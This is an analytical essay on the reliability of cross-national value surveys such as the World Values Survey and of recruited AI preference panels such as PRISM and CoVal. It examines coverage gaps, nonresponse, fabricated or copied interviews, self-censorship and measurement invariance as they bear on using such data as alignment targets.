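Leaving out 2% of adults can shift a national percentage by at most 2 points, even if everyone in Tibet and Xinjiang would have given the opposite answer to everyone else. That error hardly matters for a model meant to reflect China as a whole. But nearly all of China's Uyghurs live in Xinjiang, so a developer who wants a model to reflect Uyghur values would find almost no relevant data.

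Urban bias can also return when researchers analyse the data. The Philippine team conducted 300 interviews in Metro Manila and 300 in each of three much larger areas. Metro Manila has about 13% of the country's population but supplied a quarter of the interviews, so an unweighted analysis gives it about twice the influence its population warrants.

In some Arab countries, the WVS interviewed nobody in a large share of the provinces. Glas and Kostenko (2024), in *We have come a long way and we have a long way*, compiled these counts from the survey's field reports:

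| Country | Provinces without interviews, wave 6 | Provinces without interviews, wave 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | 18 of 24 (2013) | 0 of 24 |
| Iraq | 10 of 19 (2013) | 2 of 19 |
| Lebanon | 0 of 9 (2013) | 3 of 9 |
| Jordan | 0 of 12 (2014) | 0 of 12 |

Morocco's 2011 survey missed 7 of 16 provinces. Glas and Kostenko conclude that surveys with such gaps cannot be nationally representative, although the WVS website claims they are.

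That is probably right for Tunisia, but a province without interviews isn't always evidence of coverage error. Outside Metro Manila, the Philippine team interviewed people in only 21 of 81 provinces. It drew those provinces at random, giving larger ones a higher chance, so people in the other 60 could have been selected and their absence adds only to sampling error. If a team rules out a province in advance because it is remote or dangerous, the people there have no chance of being selected. The counts for the Arab samples don't show which of these happened. But another survey, the Arab Barometer, covered every province in Tunisia and Iraq at about the same time, so it was possible to reach them.

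Teams that give reasons for excluding areas often mention danger. The Myanmar team excluded the states of Kachin, Kayah and Chin from the start, partly because of conflict and partly because their small populations made them expensive to cover. Late in the fieldwork, war forced it to replace Rakhine with the southern region of Tanintharyi. This kept the total at 1,200 interviews, but people in a quiet region probably answer questions about security or the army differently from people in a war zone. Excluding Chin also left out a mostly Christian state in a country where almost nine in ten people are Buddhist.

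Lebanon's sampling frame listed 810,000 of the country's 877,000 households. The missing households were in the southern suburbs of Beirut and a former security zone in the far south, both largely Shia. If the missing 7.6% differed from everyone else by 40 percentage points on a question about religion and politics, the national figure would be off by 3 points.

The surveys also miss whole countries. By the end of wave 7, the WVS had never surveyed Sudan, Afghanistan or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has more than 100 million people. In sub-Saharan Africa, that wave covered only Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. According to IHSN, it did survey several countries for the first time, including Bolivia, Myanmar and Tajikistan.

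The WVS added India, the world's most populous country, only in its final update of April 2024, according to *new dataset versions*, a notice from its sister project, the European Values Study. The Indian interviews are from 2023, and the same update added Uzbekistan. Earlier editions, which researchers still use, covered 64 countries and territories. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, published more than two years after the update, reports data from 64 countries, so it probably has no Indian respondents.

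According to WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey*, each sample in the current eighth wave must cover at least 95% of a country's population, and teams may leave out very small regions for practical reasons. The Indonesian team lists 2,306 respondents from 18 of the country's 38 provinces, with none from Aceh or Papua. About 60% of the respondents are women, and in Lampung province the sample has 86 women and 23 men. A rule about geographic coverage can't prevent this kind of gender imbalance, which arises after the team has chosen where to go.

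Language can also exclude people. Teams don't have to translate the questionnaire into languages that less than 15% of the population speaks. Liu and colleagues counted more than 50 language versions in wave 7 and regard the rule as a strength of the survey. But in a country with ten equally common languages, the rule wouldn't require a translation into any of them. In Myanmar, where ethnic minorities make up about a third of the population, the team translated the questionnaire into Burmese. Interviewers recorded a language barrier at only 3 of the 1,692 households they approached. In the Philippines, where the team prepared seven local versions, they recorded one at six households. So language seems to have rarely stopped interviews in the places the teams visited. But some people must have answered in a second language, and any misunderstandings would count as measurement error.

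### Refusals and empty houses

The surveys in New Zealand and the Philippines lost people in different ways. New Zealand's team posted questionnaires to people on the electoral roll and contacted them up to four times between April and September 2019. According to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zealand*, the team drew a sample several times larger than the 1,200 people it needed but still worried about falling short. It also expected too many older respondents and too few younger ones. The roll was an excellent sampling frame, but people on it could still choose not to complete and return a long questionnaire. Because the roll includes people's ages, the team could have calculated response rates by age group, but the association's note gives no response rate.

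In the Philippines, interviewers went door to door for a week in December 2019, and Social Weather Stations published the results in detail. The response rate is the share of eligible people who gave a full interview. The cooperation rate leaves out people who never spoke to an interviewer, were too ill, or didn't share a language with the interviewer.

| Group | Response rate | Cooperation rate |
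|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 45.1% | 76.9% |
| Metro Manila | 31.2% | 58.3% |
| Urban | 36.5% | 67.1% |
| Rural | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| Men | 38.6% | 74.3% |
| Women | 54.2% | 79.8% |

Interviewers in the Philippine survey recorded 1,065 selected people as away or unavailable and 345 as refusing. Men had a lower response rate than women mostly because they were out more often. Once an interviewer reached them, they were almost as cooperative as women. The final sample still has 600 men and 600 women because interviewers kept going until they had enough of each. But the men in it probably spend more time at home than Filipino men in general, which could affect answers about work and family.

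City dwellers were harder to interview than villagers, the reverse of the old urban bias. Because the team had fixed the number of interviews in each location beforehand, interviewers had to find more substitutes in the cities. This kept the sample from becoming too rural, but the city dwellers who took part were a more select group.

Myanmar's published response rate is much higher, at 70.9%, but the two teams calculated their rates differently. The Philippine team left out 506 addresses where it couldn't establish whether an eligible person lived there, mostly because nobody was home. The Myanmar team included 171 households that it knew had no eligible member. Dividing the interviews by all addresses except those known to be ineligible puts the two on the same basis:

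| Country | Published rate | Rate on a common basis |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 45.1% | 1,200 / 3,167 = 37.9% |
| Myanmar | 70.9% | 1,200 / 1,521 = 78.9% |

The gap between the countries grows from 26 to 41 points. Some of the remaining difference may come from how carefully interviewers recorded failed visits, since a team that allows substitutes has little reason to record them all.

Less information is available about nonresponse in other countries. *World Values Survey Wave 7 in México* reports a refusal rate of 58% and says interviewers could replace people who refused or weren't in. The sample was still within 5 points of official population figures on sex, age and education. The Russian team contacted households at least three times and came within 5 points of the census on age and sex, but *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Russia* gives no response rate. Neither does the Lebanese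 note. The World Database of Happiness' catalogue entry *European/World Values Survey (2021)* describes the sample for China's 2018 survey but leaves the non-response field blank. The official record of wave 7 has no table of response rates by country. Glas and Kostenko reviewed the field reports for the Arab surveys and found the WVS's response rates "peculiarly high or absent".

Missing and inconsistent records are common in international surveys. In *Sampling and Fieldwork Practices in Europe*, Jabkowski and Kołczyńska examined the documentation of 1,537 surveys from five projects and found large differences in sample designs, fieldwork and the quality of the records. In *Multi-Project Assessments of Sample Quality in Cross-National Surveys*, Jabkowski, Cichocki and Kołczyńska (2023) call it pointless to compare published response rates across projects or over time, because some projects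 leave people they couldn't contact out of the calculation and others don't explain their method. For a Swedish survey in 2011, they found two official documents with different response rates.

### Counting the women in couples

Jabkowski and colleagues used a test that needs neither response rates nor a census. It looks only at respondents who live with a partner of the opposite sex and nobody else. Each of these households contains one man and one woman, so if interviewers choose between them at random and both are equally likely to take part, half of these respondents should be women. The test statistic is

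z = (share of women − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

where n is the number of such respondents. In a perfectly random sample, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time.

The test was applied to more than 1,100 national surveys conducted in European countries between 2002 and 2016 for four projects: the Eurobarometer, the European Quality of Life Survey, the European Social Survey and the International Social Survey Programme. About 75% showed no significant bias. That is fairly reassuring, but about five times as many surveys failed as would be expected by chance.

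The worst failures were in Slovakia. In two early rounds of the European Social Survey, the Slovak team selected named people from a population register, and z stayed below 1. When the team switched to having interviewers list households and choose someone at the door, z rose to between 10 and 12, and women made up 70 to 76% of the respondents living in couples. Jabkowski and colleagues suspect that interviewers under pressure to complete interviews took whoever was easiest to reach, and women are more often at home. Postal surveys in France and the Netherlands also did badly when they let households decide who should fill in the questionnaire.

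The WVS was not one of the four projects, and many of its samples come from countries where fieldwork is harder than in Europe. The test also misses moderate bias in small samples. With 250 respondents living in couples, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so a survey would pass if between 44% and 56% of them were women.

More importantly, the test only detects problems that change the balance between men and women within a household. A survey of only a capital city's richest districts could easily pass, and so could one that missed people who distrust researchers, if both partners were equally distrustful. A team can also produce the right balance by design. In Myanmar, interviewers had to give odd-numbered questionnaires to men and even-numbered ones to women, so the sample would be close to half women even though it left out four states and most villages.

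## How far can the recorded answers be trusted?

A survey can reach the right people and still record wrong answers. Interviewers sometimes invent interviews, office staff sometimes copy existing ones, and respondents may hide opinions that could get them into trouble. Honest answers can also mislead if people in different countries understand the same question differently.

### Interviews that never happened

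In many poorer countries, survey firms pay interviewers for each completed interview, and some interviewers fill in the questionnaire themselves because it is easier. Survey organisations normally delete the fakes they discover, so researchers seldom learn how much difference the fakes would have made. Castorena, Cohen and colleagues (2023) measured this difference in *How Worried Should We Be?*. They caught an unusually large number of fakes during a national survey of Venezuela in 2016 and 2017 and replaced them with real interviews.

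The interviewers carried electronic devices that logged their location, recorded parts of the conversation and took photographs, one of which showed an interviewer in bed. The team cancelled more than 650 of the 1,500 interviews and judged 460 of them to be entirely invented. It then paired 420 of the invented interviews with real interviews of people of the same sex and age group in the same area.

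Most of the interviewers who cheated knew what real answers looked like. Of the 79 interviewers, 46 faked at least one interview, and these 46 also conducted an average of 21.5 real ones. Half of them had completed at least five real interviews before their first fake. They seem to have faked interviews with the people who were hardest to find. Men aged 46 to 55 made up 13.6% of the fakes but 8.5% of the final sample.

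The fake interviews were fairly convincing. Castorena and colleagues compared the average answers in fake and real interviews on 113 questions and found differences on 12% to 49% of them, depending on how strict a statistical test they used. Where the averages differed, the typical gap was 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, less than half what random answers would have produced. The fake answers also varied less than the real ones on 82% of the questions, because the interviewers tended to avoid extremes when inventing answers.

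As with missing people, the shift in a survey's average is the share of fakes multiplied by the gap between fake and real answers. The 420 fakes would have been 28% of the Venezuelan sample, so a gap of 0.3 standard deviations would have moved the average by about 0.08 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that divides the country evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so the shift would be about 4 points. But Castorena and colleagues estimate that interviewers fake no more than about 2 to 5% of interviews in a typical large survey. With 3% fakes and the same gap, the shift would be less than half a point.

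So fabrication at ordinary levels should barely affect an alignment target. The main doubt is whether the fabricated answers from Venezuela were typical. The interviewers there knew the team was monitoring them, which gave them a reason to fake carefully. Interviewers who expect no checks may be less careful.

### Copied interviews and the 85% rule

Copying a row in a data file takes even less effort than inventing an interview. It requires access to the file, so the culprit is more likely to be someone in the survey firm's office than an interviewer. Copying can also be accidental, as when a clerk enters the same paper form twice.

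Slomczynski, Powałko and Krauze (2017), in *Non-unique Records in International Survey Projects*, calculated how often two people would give identical answers to a whole questionnaire by chance. Their calculation is a version of the birthday problem, the puzzle of how likely it is that two people in a room share a birthday. For N respondents and k unrelated yes-or-no questions,

probability of at least one duplicate ≈ 1 − exp(−N² / 2^(k+1))

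The average survey in the collection had 1,330 respondents and 228 questions. Even if only 30 of those questions were unrelated, chance would produce a duplicate in roughly one survey in 1,200. Duplicates appeared in 162 of the 1,721 surveys, or about one in eleven.

Among the 22 projects examined, the World Values Survey (WVS) had the highest proportion of surveys with duplicate records, with 36 of the 184 it conducted between 1981 and 2008 affected. However, duplicates made up only 0.8% of all WVS records. Across the projects, just over half of the affected surveys had a single duplicate, while 14 surveys contained 80% of all duplicates. The worst case was Latinobarómetro's 2000 survey of Ecuador, in which 733 of the 1,200 records were non-unique.

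A search for exact duplicates misses anyone who copies an interview and then changes a few answers. Kuriakose and Robbins (2015), in *Don't Get Duped*, wrote a program to catch such near-duplicates. It compares each respondent with every other and records each respondent's highest percentage of matching answers. If Ana agrees with Ben on 75% of the questions and with Carla on 25%, her score is 75%.

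One test for suspicious survey data finds the largest share of questions on which each respondent's answers match any other respondent's. In 100,000 simulated surveys, each with 1,000 people answering 100 yes-or-no questions at random, this share averaged 66% and never exceeded 85%. In two long-running American surveys, it exceeded 85% for fewer than one respondent in 2,000. The test therefore flags any survey in which more than 5% of respondents match someone else on more than 85% of questions. It flagged nearly one in five of the 1,008 international surveys tested. According to Good Authority's *Can you trust international surveys?* (2016), it flagged 5% of surveys in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 26% elsewhere.

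Pew Research Center, which runs many international surveys, rejected the method. In *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys*, Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016) objected that the simulation treated every question as a coin toss. On a yes-or-no question where opinion is evenly split, two random people agree half the time. If 90% of people say yes, two random people agree 82% of the time, because both say yes in 81% of pairs and both say no in another 1%. Real questionnaires contain many lopsided questions, so honest people match more often than in the simulation.

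When Simmons and colleagues reran the simulation with 60 evenly split questions, almost no honest respondents exceeded the 85% threshold. In a typical survey with questions of varying popularity, 15% exceeded it with 60 questions and 91% with 20. They then applied the rule to four of Pew's American telephone polls, in which supervisors monitored interviewers live, and between 12% and 39% of respondents exceeded the threshold. In a large survey about religion, 39% of Mormons did, compared with 1% of Jews, probably because Mormons agree with one another more about religion, not because more of them were invented. Wheeler's *Survey duplicates and other stuff* also reports simulations in which random answers passed the threshold.

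Robbins replied in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016). He called 85% "not a magic number" and said that a flag is a reason to investigate, since some flagged surveys would turn out to be sound. He also defended the program as useful because it had helped the Arab Barometer, a survey project he directs, find a small set of fabricated interviews and had revealed that another project had published the wrong data file.

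Pew's objection is weaker for the WVS than for Pew's own polls, which asked everyone only about 30 to 50 questions. WVS questionnaires average more than 200, and people rarely match on 85% of that many questions. But matching also depends on the population. When Simmons and colleagues drew random sets of 100 or 120 questions from a survey of Lebanon that had passed the 85% test, they found more high matches than in similar sets from an American survey. A threshold based on American data could therefore flag honest surveys in countries where people agree more.

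The rule also misses invented interviews. All the Venezuelan fakes scored below 85% because the interviewers had made up new answers instead of copying old ones. A developer who cleans a dataset by deleting everyone above the threshold would keep most invented interviews and might remove honest members of close-knit groups. If those groups are small minorities, deleting their members could do more harm than leaving the copied interviews in.

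### Two surveys of the same Arab countries

Checking individual records can't show whether a survey's percentages are right, so Glas and Kostenko compared 16 WVS surveys of Arab countries with 16 Arab Barometer surveys. The surveys they compared were usually from the same year or consecutive years, and only Morocco had a longer gap. Both projects interviewed adults face to face and asked similar questions about trust in other people, trust in the police, and whether men have a stronger claim to university education or make better political leaders.

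If two surveys of the same population disagree, at least one must be wrong. If they agree, both may be right, or both may be wrong in the same way. Glas and Kostenko measured disagreement with an index of dissimilarity, which is half the sum of the differences between the two surveys' percentages:

dissimilarity = ½ × sum over answers of |WVS share − Arab Barometer share|

Suppose 40% of people in one survey strongly agree with a statement, and 20% each agree, disagree and strongly disagree. In the other survey, the shares are 30%, 30%, 25% and 15%. The differences are 10, 10, 5 and 5 points, and the index is half their sum, or 15%. This means 15% of the people in one survey would have to change their answers for the two surveys to match.

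For trust in the police and the two questions on gender equality, the average index was 16 to 17%. Chance explains little of this, since two perfect random samples of 1,200 people would typically differ by about 3% on a question with four equally popular answers. Arab Barometer respondents were usually more trusting and more supportive of gender equality. A developer who used that survey as a target would get a noticeably more liberal model of the same countries than one who used the WVS.

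Answers about general trust differed less between surveys, with an average index of 9%. Glas and Kostenko take this as a sign that general trust is a more stable attitude. But that question had only two possible answers, while the others had four, and more options give surveys more ways to differ. In the example above, merging the answers into "agree" and "disagree" gives 60% and 40% in both surveys, and the index falls from 15% to zero. Some of the apparent stability of general trust therefore probably comes from having fewer possible answers.

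Glas and Kostenko also tested whether the surveys agreed about who holds each attitude. They estimated how each of the four attitudes was related to sex, age, education, employment and being single, in every country where they had the data. In 35% of these tests, the relationship differed significantly between the surveys. In about half of those cases, it was just stronger in one survey. In the rest, 17% of all tests, a researcher's conclusion would have depended on which survey they used. In Iraq in 2013, for example, being single was associated with more trust in the police in one survey and less in the other.

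Many AI projects describe a person to a model, for instance by sex, age and education, and train it to predict that person's answers. In Algeria in 2013–14, Tunisia in 2013 and Iraq in 2018, at least 30% of the relationships such a model would learn depended on the choice of survey. In Libya, Kuwait and Morocco, only 5% did.

Faked data might seem the obvious explanation. Glas and Kostenko calculated the share of respondents in each survey who matched someone else on at least 85% of questions, and collected what the projects reported about supervision:

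| Survey | Near-duplicates | Interviews reportedly supervised |
|---|---|---|
| WVS, Algeria 2013–14 | 19.5% | 22% |
| Arab Barometer, Egypt 2013 | 19% | 100% |
| WVS, Morocco 2011 | 16% | not reported |
| WVS, Kuwait 2014 | 10.2% | none |
| Arab Barometer, Iraq 2013 | 7.4% | 100% |
| WVS, Egypt 2013 | 7.4% | none |
| WVS, Lebanon 2013 | 1.2% | none |
| WVS, Jordan 2014 | none | 99% |

All the other surveys were below 5%, although the paper's text also counts the 2018 WVS survey of Egypt as a problem case, while its table lists that survey's rate as 0.6%. Reported supervision is a poor guide to quality. The Arab Barometer reports 100% supervision in every country, including Egypt, where nearly one in five respondents was a near-duplicate. The WVS had no supervision in Lebanon and almost no near-duplicates there.

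The Algerian case is the most suspicious. One company, Okba Com, conducted both surveys there, but the Arab Barometer survey had a near-duplicate rate of only 0.6%. If Algerians were unusually like-minded, both surveys would have shown it. Differences between the questionnaires might explain some of the gap, but copying seems more likely.

Even so, copying didn't cause the disagreements. When Glas and Kostenko removed the suspicious records, only 8 of the 23 affected dissimilarity scores improved, all slightly, and 99 of the 115 affected relationships stayed the same. Kuwait and Morocco had few changed conclusions despite many near-duplicates. Iraq in 2018 had some of the most changed conclusions, with almost no near-duplicates.

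Copying interviews more or less at random does little damage to averages, because the copies have about the same average as the originals. The main loss is precision. If every suspicious record in Algeria belonged to a pair of one real interview and one copy, about 118 people would count twice, and the effective sample size would fall from 1,200 to about 1,000. Copying does more harm if the copied people are unusual, for example if they all live near the firm's office.

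Differences between the samples were the other possible explanation. Glas and Kostenko reweighted each Arab Barometer sample to match the corresponding WVS sample in sex, age, education, marital status and employment. The dissimilarity changed by less than one percentage point in 44 of 63 comparisons, fell by at least one point in 12 and rose by at least one point in seven. Reweighting increased the number of changed conclusions in nine of the 16 pairs of surveys.

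They conclude that differences between the samples explain very little, but their test supports this only for differences on those five traits. The weights didn't account for where people lived, although the WVS had left out most of Tunisia's provinces in 2013, and they couldn't correct for differences in people's willingness to talk to interviewers. Two samples can match on measured traits and still contain people with different opinions, just as the Indian vaccination survey matched the census and was still 14 points wrong.

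### Fear, silence and questions nobody asked

The remaining explanation is that people gave socially desirable answers, meaning the answers they thought the interviewer, a listening relative or the government wanted. Earlier research had suggested that the interviewer's sex and the presence of others in the room affect what people say about gender. The projects don't consistently publish either detail, so Glas and Kostenko couldn't test this explanation directly and relied on three indirect signs.

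They first looked at how often people left questions unanswered, on the theory that frightened people would skip sensitive ones. Only about 3% of answers were missing on average, though the rate was much higher for the WVS's gender questions in Morocco. Next they checked whether the two projects' results differed more in less democratic countries. They did so only on general trust, the least sensitive topic, and the correlation was weak. Finally, they compared topics and found that the projects' results differed more on gender equality than on general trust, as one would expect if people were censoring themselves.

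None of this is strong evidence either way. The last comparison has the flaw already described, since the gender questions had four answer options and the trust question had two. The test on democracy has a more serious problem, which Glas and Kostenko acknowledge. It can't detect an error that fear causes in both surveys. If everyone in a dictatorship gives the same safe answer to both projects, the surveys will agree closely even though both are wrong.

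Fear may have affected answers about trust in the police more than answers about gender equality. Trust in the police accounted for 21 of the changed conclusions, compared with 11 or 12 for each of the other attitudes. People may well have been more careful about criticising the police to some interviewers than to others, but opinions of the police can also change quickly after a protest or a crackdown, and the surveys were sometimes months apart.

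Researchers can measure self-censorship more directly with a list experiment. They divide the sample at random. One half sees three harmless statements and reports how many it agrees with, but not which ones. The other half sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the president". No individual answer gives away an opinion of the president (unless someone agrees with everything or nothing), but the difference between the averages estimates his support:

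support = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

If the averages are 2.1 and 1.5, support is 60%. If 85% of people say they support him when asked directly, about 25% of the population is hiding its opinion.

The results vary widely between countries. Timothy Frye and colleagues ran list experiments in Russia in early 2015 and put support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within 10 points of the figure from direct questions. They concluded that his popularity was largely real. In China, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found a gap of roughly 25 points on questions about support for the regime. On an evenly divided question, a survey with a bias that large would be no more accurate than about four random interviews, however many people it included.

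List experiments are much less precise than direct questions. With 600 people in each half and a standard deviation of about one in their counts, the standard error is nearly 6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 1,200 people answering directly. Researchers therefore need very large samples to detect modest self-censorship, and they couldn't turn every question in a 200-question survey into a list. The Russian and Chinese results also concern support for governments. Questions about religion or homosexuality may be just as risky in some countries, but few people anywhere have much reason to lie about whether children should learn to be thrifty.

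Item nonresponse is easier to detect than a false answer because it leaves a gap in the data. Its bias follows the same formula as the bias from people who refuse the whole interview. If 3% skip a question, their missing answers can't put the resulting percentage off by more than 3 points. But if 30% say "don't know" to a question about the army, and most of them are critics avoiding a risky answer, the error could be very large.

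A low rate of missing answers doesn't prove that people felt free to speak. Refusing to say whether you trust the police can look like criticism, so a frightened person may find it safer to praise them. An interviewer who invents an interview can also fill in every answer. The 3% average in the Arab surveys could come from people who spoke freely or from people who gave approved answers.

Some answers are missing because nobody asked the question. The 2018 WVS in Egypt left out trust in the police, although the Arab Barometer asked Egyptians about it that year. An official may have objected, a local firm may have been cautious, or someone may have made a mistake. Weighting cannot recover the missing answers. A developer who averages trust in the police over the countries with data would leave Egypt out of the target, possibly without noticing. If governments do block such questions, the countries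 where criticism is most dangerous will be the most likely to drop out.

### Do the same words measure the same values?

Even if everyone answers truthfully, a researcher comparing countries has to assume that the questions measure the same thing in each country. The longest argument about this in WVS research concerns scales, which combine answers to several questions into one score. One well-known scale, the index of emancipative values, draws on opinions about topics such as gender equality, divorce and abortion. The political scientist Christian Welzel developed it from earlier work with Ronald Inglehart, the founder of the WVS.

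The usual way to check a scale is to test its measurement invariance. The test assumes that an underlying attitude produces each answer:

answer = starting point + strength × attitude + error

Each question has its own starting point, which is the answer that someone with an average attitude would give, and its own strength, which is how much the answer changes as the attitude does. If each question's strength is the same in every country, researchers can compare how the attitude relates to other things, such as age. To compare national averages, they also need each question's starting point to be the same. Otherwise people in two countries could hold identical attitudes and receive different scores, perhaps because a translator chose a harsher word for "justifiable". If that lowers the answers to one of four questions by two points on a ten-point scale, the country's average across the four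 questions falls by half a point, even though the two countries' values are the same.

Alemán and Woods tested WVS value scales in this way in 2015 and found that they weren't comparable across countries. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, describes a similar attempt with Hermann Dülmer in which the countries differed so much that the statistical models never reached a solution.

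Welzel and Inglehart (2015) replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that the test was the wrong standard, and that a scale should be judged by whether it relates to other things as theory predicts. They argued that the answers behind emancipative values could fail to correlate with one another among individuals while the national averages were strongly related to other features of countries. In a response that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complained that scholars were throwing out useful measures because they cared too much about internal coherence.

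Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, added the mathematical argument that answers have little room to vary together when a country's average is close to one end of the answer scale. For example, a survey might ask two yes-or-no questions, whether abortion is acceptable and whether divorce is. In a country where half the people accept each, the correlation between the answers can be as high as 1. In a country where 5% accept abortion and 50% accept divorce, it can't exceed 0.23, even if everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce. A researcher using an invariance test based on ordinary correlations could take the lower correlation as evidence that people in the two countries understand the questions differently, when only the share who say yes differs.

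Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answered that better statistical methods already deal with this. These methods treat a yes as a sign that someone's attitude has passed a threshold, and let the threshold differ between questions. In the example, they would find a perfect relationship between the two attitudes in both countries, because the answers fit a single attitude with a higher threshold for abortion. Researchers can therefore address the problem at the ends of the scale by choosing a suitable test rather than abandoning testing.

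A second disagreement is about what a value scale is. In the standard model, the attitude causes the answers, so the answers should be correlated. Welzel and his colleagues treat emancipative values more like a price index, which adds up the prices of bread, rent and bus fares without assuming that they rise together. On that view, weak correlations between the answers are not a defect. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's team gives too little theoretical reason for treating values this way and ignores how hard such an index is to validate. According to *Advancing Comparative Research*, an editorial on comparative survey methods, theory should settle the choice between the two models before any statistical test.

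The third objection from Meuleman and colleagues is the most damaging: comparing a scale's national averages with other facts about countries already assumes that the averages are comparable. Self-censorship could make that assumption false. If people in dictatorships hide liberal opinions, their countries will score lower on emancipative values. The scale would then be closely related to democracy partly because it measures fear, but this would count as a success by Welzel's standard.

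Welzel's team went on to argue in *Against the Mainstream* that differences between national averages on closed scales can make a test fail through arithmetic alone. They are right that a failed test doesn't prove that people understood the questions differently. But comparing countries requires positive evidence that people understood the questions in the same way, and strong correlations with other national statistics are weak evidence of that.

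Training on single questions instead of scales doesn't remove the problem. A question's wording may still be harsher in one language than in another, and invariance tests can't detect this from a single question because they need several about the same attitude. How much this matters depends on what the model is for. If a model answers Japanese users in Japanese and was trained on Japanese responses to the same Japanese wording, "very important" doesn't need to be as strong in Portuguese. The phrase does need to be equally strong across languages if a researcher gives a model the English questionnaire and scores its answers against 60 countries. Otherwise, the researcher would count differences in wording as differences between the model's values and each country's.

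## Do the people recruited to judge AI behaviour represent the public?

A developer can recruit people to judge a chatbot's replies instead of reusing questions from old surveys. This reduces specification error, because participants judge the behaviour the developer wants to set. But developers usually recruit from opt-in panels, whose members sign up to do online tasks for money. Nobody can work out each person's chance of being selected, so a margin of error is a poor measure of how far the panel's views are from the public's.

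Early rating panels were also tiny. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that 28 people, all living in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback for an influential set of ratings that Anthropic published in 2022. Later projects recruited hundreds or thousands of people, often in many countries, which greatly reduced sampling error but did much less to reduce coverage error.

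### A world that reads English

PRISM was an attempt to collect preference data from more of the world. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. Participants described their values, talked with chatbots about topics they chose, and scored up to four competing replies to their opening message. The dataset covers 21 models.

The project describes its participants as coming from 75 countries, counting by birthplace. They lived in 38 countries, and 48% of them lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. None lived in India, China, Nigeria, Indonesia, Pakistan or Bangladesh, which together contain nearly half the world's population, although nine were born in India, 19 in Nigeria and four in China. Of the 50 participants born in the Middle East, 47 were from Israel. Muslims made up 2% of the sample, compared with about a quarter of humanity, and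 59% of participants had a university degree.

The design explains part of this. Prolific could supply census-matched samples only for the US and the UK, and each needed at least 300 people. Elsewhere, Kirk and colleagues set up 33 national studies and capped the larger ones so that no country would dominate its region. They also required fluent English. They point out that other researchers can drop or shrink the American and British samples. Doing so would correct the proportions but wouldn't add anyone living in Lagos or Delhi.

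The two matched samples are better evidence about their own countries. They match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, apart from some imbalances that the researchers partly corrected. But even a perfect random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points, and smaller groups are less reliable. One model fell seven places in PRISM's ranking when only participants from Asia were counted, but that group had at most 60 people. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 from the whole dataset, the results varied so much that no model clearly stood out among the top ten.

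OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise to test the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. About a third lived in the United States, roughly eight times the country's share of the world's population. Each participant ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts, and a reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used these disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec and adopted some of the changes.

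Participants could explain their rankings in their own language, but they had to be able to read English. OpenAI acknowledges that this and other entry criteria introduced selection bias. In Japan or Chile, adults who read English comfortably are likely to be younger and better educated than other adults. Age and education often affect views on politics and sex, two of the topics on which participants disagreed with the Model Spec. The 80% figure may also be partly circular. OpenAI notes that it had already trained the ranking model on human preference data. If those data came from people like the participants, some of the agreement would come from recruiting similar people twice.

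OpenAI says its systems should reflect the values of "all the people we serve". If that means ChatGPT's users, the number of Americans in the sample is less of a problem than if the sample were meant to represent humanity. But many users don't read English, and defining the population as users leaves out people who are affected by the technology without using it.

### How CoVal condenses the answers

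The same participants also wrote and rated criteria for a good reply, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned these into a public dataset. For each prompt, participants saw six ready-made criteria, rated each from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. One version, CoVal-full, keeps all the criteria, including contradictory ones. The other, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt.

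One prompt is a question about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion is to give the Islamic context and another is to avoid religious commentary. The core version includes neither. Its criteria are a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of gender equality, and simple analogies. People in Senegal, which is overwhelmingly Muslim, might well consider the religious context essential.

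Another prompt comes from a parent who wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One of the four core criteria is that the model should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. There is no global consensus on this. In Kenya, one of the 19 countries, large majorities tell pollsters that society should not accept homosexuality. Hitzig and colleagues say the core version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

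The full version has the opposite weakness. When scoring a model's reply, each criterion that the reply meets contributes

contribution = average rating × fourth root of the number of people who rated it

Only the person who wrote an extra criterion rated it. If that person gave it a 10, it contributes 10 to the score. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average also contributes 10, because the average is multiplied by the fourth root of 16, which is 2. One enthusiastic volunteer can therefore have as much influence as 16 moderately favourable ones. This preserves unusual opinions but makes the score depend more on who happened to sign up.

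To check the scores, Hitzig and colleagues ran a second study with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. The criteria predicted which of two replies a person would prefer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They predicted the group's average ranking correctly on about 75% of pairs. Results were similar for the original and new participants.

About a third of the original participants did not return for the second study. If they differed from the others by 15 points on some question, the returning group's results would differ from the original pool's by about 5 points. The new participants had also volunteered, so the similar results show that the criteria work for other volunteers, but not that they work for people who never join panels.

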